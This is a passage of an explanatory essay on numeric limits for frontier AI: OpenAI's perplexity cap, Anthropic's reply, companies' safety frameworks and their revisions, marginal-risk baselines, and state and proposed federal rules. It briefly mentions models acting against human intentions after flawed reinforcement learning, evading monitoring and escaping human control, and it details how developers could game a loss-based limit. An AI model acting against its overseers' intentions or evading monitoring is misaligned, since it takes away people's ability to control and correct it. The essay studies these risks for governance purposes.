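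The condition for going further is also undefined. A limit on perplexity would be a rule, but "well enough to understand and monitor" is open-ended until someone specifies the milestone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the November statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems about right if each developer decides for itself when it has met the condition, but too harsh if an independent body decides.

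Perplexity has advantages over the alternatives. Developers already measure it, and Lorica (2026) accepts in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. It also captures improvements in method that a compute threshold misses, since a model that learns more from the same computation gets a lower score.

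### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and developers reward good results. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much this second stage can add. The figures come from Lorica and from *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit' for AI, Anthropic responds"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技).

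| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

As the limit tightened, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss on OpenAI's own graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's score, it would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now might restrict developers more than one adopted in 2023 would have.

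Kaplan's second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. Developers usually want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a loss that looks high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z would give a probability of zero to any token containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. For example, a developer could make a model with a true log-perplexity of 0.65 give a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to one rare token in every thousand. Each of these tokens would add about 92 to the sum, and the average would rise to about 0.74.

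Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors who could read the training methods and data would catch obvious tricks. The auditors could also try to recover the hidden ability through further training. But it may be unclear what counts as a trick. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and this could also change its score.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one developer's system divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's divides it into 195, the first model scores 130/130 = 1.00 and the second scores 130/195 = 0.67. The second would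 appear to have passed Pachocki's window, even though the models are equally capable. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. One way would be to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Like the Dutch, the developers would need to prescribe the whole calculation, including the text to use.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make models more dangerous at any given level of ability.

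Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the developers lifted it after a year, or one of them broke it, they could apply a year's discoveries at once, and so could thieves. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They think the extra time would probably be worthwhile, and that developers could correct the rule as its faults became clear. They also think a concrete metric is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing argument that a model is safe.

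Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Each is more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but also harder to measure, as METR's finding about research capabilities suggests. A developer that wanted to avoid a limit would therefore have more to dispute.

### Few decisions and irreversible errors

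A numeric limit for frontier AI looks hard to justify under the break-even condition for rules. With the costs in the original example, a rule broke even at the 57th case. If all frontier developers together made 12 major release decisions a year, reaching that case would take almost five years. The cases would also differ greatly, as GPT-4.5 and o3 did, so a rule that suited the first few might not suit later ones. Developers could reduce the cost of writing the rule by adopting an existing number, but that number would still need revising.

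The condition also includes the losses from errors, which for frontier AI may outweigh everything else. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 in the units of that example. An open-ended test wrongly allows a catastrophic model in one case in 1,000, an average loss of 10 per case, and wrongly forbids good models, which adds a loss of 1 per case. A numeric limit is cruder and forbids more good models, which raises that second loss to 3. But officials find it harder to argue their way around a numeric limit, so it allows a catastrophic model in only one case in 2,000, an average loss of 5. The total loss per case is therefore 11 under the open-ended test and 8 under the numeric limit.

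| | Wrongly allowing models, per case | Wrongly forbidding models, per case | Total errors, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended test | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Numeric limit, one catastrophe in 2,000 cases | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Numeric limit, one catastrophe in 800 cases | 12.5 | 3 | 15.5 |

If both cost the same to apply and the limit costs 45 more to write, the limit saves 3 per case, and its total savings exceed the extra writing cost from the 16th case, in the second year. But if the limit uses a poor stand-in for risk, it might let through one catastrophic model in 800, as in the last row, and would then never recover that cost. The choice depends on whether the limit fails once in 2,000 cases or once in 800, and nobody could tell these rates apart without thousands of releases.

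Irreversible errors also limit what a regulator can learn from experience. If an agency sets a risk limit for boilers too high, it will see some accidents and can lower the limit. If a model could help cause a pandemic, the first accident might be the one the limit was supposed to prevent. A regulator who wrongly holds a model back can usually allow its release later. Delay also does permanent harm, for instance if patients die before a model helps find a treatment, but this harm builds up gradually and leaves time to reconsider.

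This difference is a reason for caution, but an official who compares options can also be cautious, by counting the value of being able to change course later. The difference does favour a strict trigger over a strict limit, because a trigger that is too strict delays the developer by some weeks for further tests, while a limit that is too strict keeps the model and all its benefits off the market until someone changes the number.

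## Do thresholds hold when AI developers compete?

Announcing a limit in advance is supposed to make it harder to abandon later. AI developers have been announcing limits for themselves since 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks. In May 2024, a larger group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

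*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise by publishing a safety framework and six, including Mistral AI, that had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed on to the promise nor published a framework.

### What the frameworks fix in advance

The table shows the numbers in four of these frameworks. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the others from passages that Stelling and colleagues cite.

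| Developer and version | Numbers in the framework | Left without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research: progress at twice the normal rate, or models that can replace all its researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | How probable a catastrophe may be |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Self-improvement: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | How probable severe harm may be |
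| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels, on a scale from the research organisation RAND | What counts as severe harm, and how probable it may be |
| xAI, August 2025 | Misuse: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | How probable such harm may be, and any tolerance for loss of control |

None of the four states a full risk threshold, with both a harm and a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, covers 5,000 deaths but includes no probability. Readers can't tell from it whether the company would release a model with a one in ten chance of killing that many people, or one with a one in ten million chance.

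Anthropic's most precise threshold is met only if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate, automated research is a plausible and substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year as the year before, and get three times as much out of each unit, effective computation grows ninefold a year. Twice that rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

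### How Anthropic's commitments changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came close to the kind of promise that works in the waiver example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to consult governments first. Anthropic lists later changes and its reasons for them in a changelog.

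| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. Dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin and doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, nobody can yet calculate the right margin, and a short interval left too little time for thorough work |
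| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its next security standard had to stop | The threats at that level come mainly from large numbers of users, or from AI systems themselves |
| February 2026 | Turned safeguards it had promised unconditionally into recommendations for the whole industry | Total risk depends on every developer |
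| April and July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold | The old wording could cover faster researchers without faster progress |

Some of these changes look like ordinary maintenance. In its online version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and says the delay produced better tests. A rule against such a delay would be a bad one. The May 2025 change is harder to judge, because it came eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The reason may be sound, but the timing invites suspicion, as it would if a regulator relaxed a limit while an application was pending.

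Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went furthest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected it to upset people who had thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning making commitments it could not later escape. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. If so, the original promise was weaker than it looked, and outsiders who relied on it had misjudged how likely the company was to keep it.

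Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold then in force, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed the policy to escape the threshold. Later events suggest that it did not avoid the threshold by redefining it. The July revision excluded cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, but Anthropic still decided in November that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, according to a filing with the US securities regulator quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

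Crossing the threshold now has milder consequences than it would have had under the 2023 policy. Anthropic plans measures such as comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, but it must delay development only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, although the pressure to hurry is likely to be strongest then.

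Anthropic has nevertheless held back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows the company to pause in any circumstances it chooses. A developer can therefore show restraint without a binding limit, but it can also end the pause when it likes, so its competitors cannot count on the pause to continue.

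Other companies have changed their thresholds with less explanation. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on cyberattack tests. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adjustment from a weakened commitment unless the company provides a changelog and its reasons.

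### When does one developer's restraint reduce the risk?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a system with high or critical capability but without comparable safeguards (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that an adjustment would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must then announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

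At least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI says that protecting its own model reduces risk less when a rival's model is unsafe. Google DeepMind says that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic says that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

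Invented numbers can illustrate the companies' reasoning. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and each developer's safeguards would stop a certain attacker half the time. If the attacker tries all five models and the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one model helps is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If one developer raises its safeguards' success rate to 99%, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.99 × 0.5⁴, or 94%. If all five do so, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%.

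The result is different when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each of the five models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 4.9%. A developer that made its own model completely safe would reduce this to 3.9%, removing about a fifth of the risk whatever the others did. The companies' reasoning is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Williams and colleagues think that several uncontrolled models might make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. They add that accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use models with weak safeguards.

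Even for misuse, a developer that lowers its safeguards to a rival's level leaves the total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The developer also has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic was still unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model, and it would presumably judge a rival's model less accurately.

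OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than its rival prevents OpenAI from joining a race in which each company undercuts the last, but it sets no minimum level of protection. If the rival's safeguards stopped 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could satisfy this part of the clause by stopping 81%, and if the rival fell to 60%, by stopping 61%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

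An AI developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so could also be liable for the resulting harm. Suppose a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, according to Williams and colleagues, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm the owners caused together. A developer that recognised a risk before relaxing its safeguards might find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

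### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

The competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. This applies the option-relative view to AI. A developer compares the world where it releases the model with the world where it does not, which includes all the dangerous things people can already do.

Koessler and colleagues generally favour this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also find it unclear what belongs in the baseline. It might include other companies' models, the developer's own earlier models or even models that competitors have yet to release. If every company included the reckless releases it expected from competitors, each could use that expectation to justify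 a reckless release of its own.

The choice of baseline matters more as developers release more models. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' policies were inconsistent in saying which they used. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

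Suppose each release raises risk by 10% over the previous one. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level. A developer that allows increases of up to 10% over existing models would approve all ten. If it had instead allowed a total increase of 50% over a baseline fixed at the start, the fifth release would exceed the limit, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. At 12 releases a year, the risk would be almost ten times its original level after two years.

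A moving baseline also gives a developer a reason to divide a large step into small ones. A single model that multiplied the risk by 2.6 would fail the 10% test, but the developer could reach the same level through ten approved releases, each of which raised the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with a developer's own previous model as a slippery slope when the new model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it.

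The opposite mistake is to ignore what is already available. Suppose AI models that anyone can download have raised a group's yearly chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%. A new model of the same ability would leave the chance at 3%. A limit that allows a rise of only one percentage point from the level before AI would still block the new model, and people would lose its benefits without becoming any safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what exists, and that a comparison on the day of release misses what people may do by modifying the model afterwards.

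A developer can avoid both mistakes by reporting two figures, the total risk since a fixed date and the amount the new model adds. The total shows when the industry as a whole has gone too far, and the added amount helps the developer decide whether to release the model. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic has adopted part of this, and says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best models of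 2023.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the rival's release. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a developer can reasonably count it as a fixed part of the baseline. But a company can still withdraw a model that it hosts on its own computers, or improve its safeguards. If two companies each treat the other's hosted model as fixed, each has an excuse to leave its own unprotected, even though both could act.

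### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the organisation SaferAI, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks commit the companies to doing. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

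Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta led with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company defined its tolerance by combining a severity with a probability, and none documented a process for choosing it. The companies did little better at defining success for their safeguards. None gave a measurable target for preventing misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get round the model's restrictions.

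These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the rewrite. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the scored frameworks, from the Emirati company G42. The criteria also rest on the assumption that a company should state a risk tolerance, preferably in numbers. The low scores therefore show that AI developers have not adopted this practice, but not that adopting it would make them safer.

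### A common minimum

If restraint by one developer does little against misuse but restraint by all of them does a great deal, the obvious remedy is a shared threshold. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a method for setting one. Each company could set a stricter threshold but not a looser one, and all would measure their models the same way so that auditors could compare them.

For misuse, they start with the expected harm from each method of attack, which is the number of attempts per year (N) times the probability of success (P) times the harm per success (h). The harm a model adds is N × P × h with the model minus N × P × h without it. They multiply this added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted users can, and possibly higher if anyone can download it.

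Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $2 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. If a model raised the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm would be $360 million, so the model would add $160 million. An exposure factor of 0.2 for vetted users would reduce the added harm to $32 million, and a factor of 3 for a downloadable version would raise it to $480 million. Under a $100 million limit on added harm, the developer could offer the model to vetted users but not to the public. A capability threshold alone could not distinguish these cases, because the model's ability is the same in all three.

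As before, the numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They describe their attack volumes, success probabilities and exposure factors as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number. For AI research, they did not estimate harm and instead proposed a threshold like Anthropic's, based on the rate of progress.

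The existing frameworks also differ widely. OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same danger, so a common version seems achievable. But neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's "critical" threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It had said that it could not yet define one, and in February 2026 it dropped the category. A common minimum would also have to bind developers that never made the Seoul promise. An attacker who tries five models, as in the example, would still have a 52% chance of getting help if four of them had excellent safeguards and the fifth had safeguards that worked half the time.

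### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws address catastrophic risks, meaning those that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

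These figures define how large a harm must be before the duties apply. They don't cap the probability of such a harm, so neither is a risk limit. If a developer thinks its model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to 100 deaths, it must deal with the risk, but the figures don't determine whether it may release the model.

California penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which makes their voluntary promises more credible but also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to stop 99% of dangerous requests has broken its word if it stops 98%, but a violation is harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Norway's oil companies, which also wrote their own limits, chose ones they could easily meet. Anthropic deals with such legal requirements in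 separate compliance documents, so it can revise its more ambitious voluntary policy without changing its legal commitments.

### Who could stop a training run?

A government could go further and decide whether a developer may proceed. The United States has so far relied on voluntary measures. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies still make the final decision about whether to proceed.

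*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would take some decisions away from developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The government could block risky training. The legislation would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic's policy envisages a related system in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

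Officials with the power to block training would have to make an open-ended judgment about the risk of a model that does not exist yet. The FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that such a power is of little use to officials who do not understand the technology. The evaluators inside the companies might supply that knowledge. A compulsory wait is closer to a rule, because officials would not have to estimate risk. They would need to establish that a model was much stronger than its predecessor and then count the days, though developers would have reason to argue about what "much stronger" means.

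The head of a leading developer proposed these rules, so critics could call them regulatory capture. The rules could burden smaller competitors more than that developer. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The leading companies also know the most about the subject, so officials might adopt definitions and tests that suit those companies.

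The compulsory wait fits the charge less well. It would delay the developers with the strongest models first, Anthropic among them, and give others time to catch up. It would protect the leaders only if it also applied to companies that were still behind. A law could address the cost of audits by exempting small developers whose models were not at the frontier. It could limit the influence over definitions by having a public body write them and publish its reasons, so that smaller companies and critics could challenge them.

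A national law would not end competition between countries. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic makes the same argument about careless companies. The same essay describes an earlier proposal that the United States coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Without such coordination, a government that can block a training run at home will have to decide whether to keep a limit that its rivals do not share, as Anthropic had to in February 2026.
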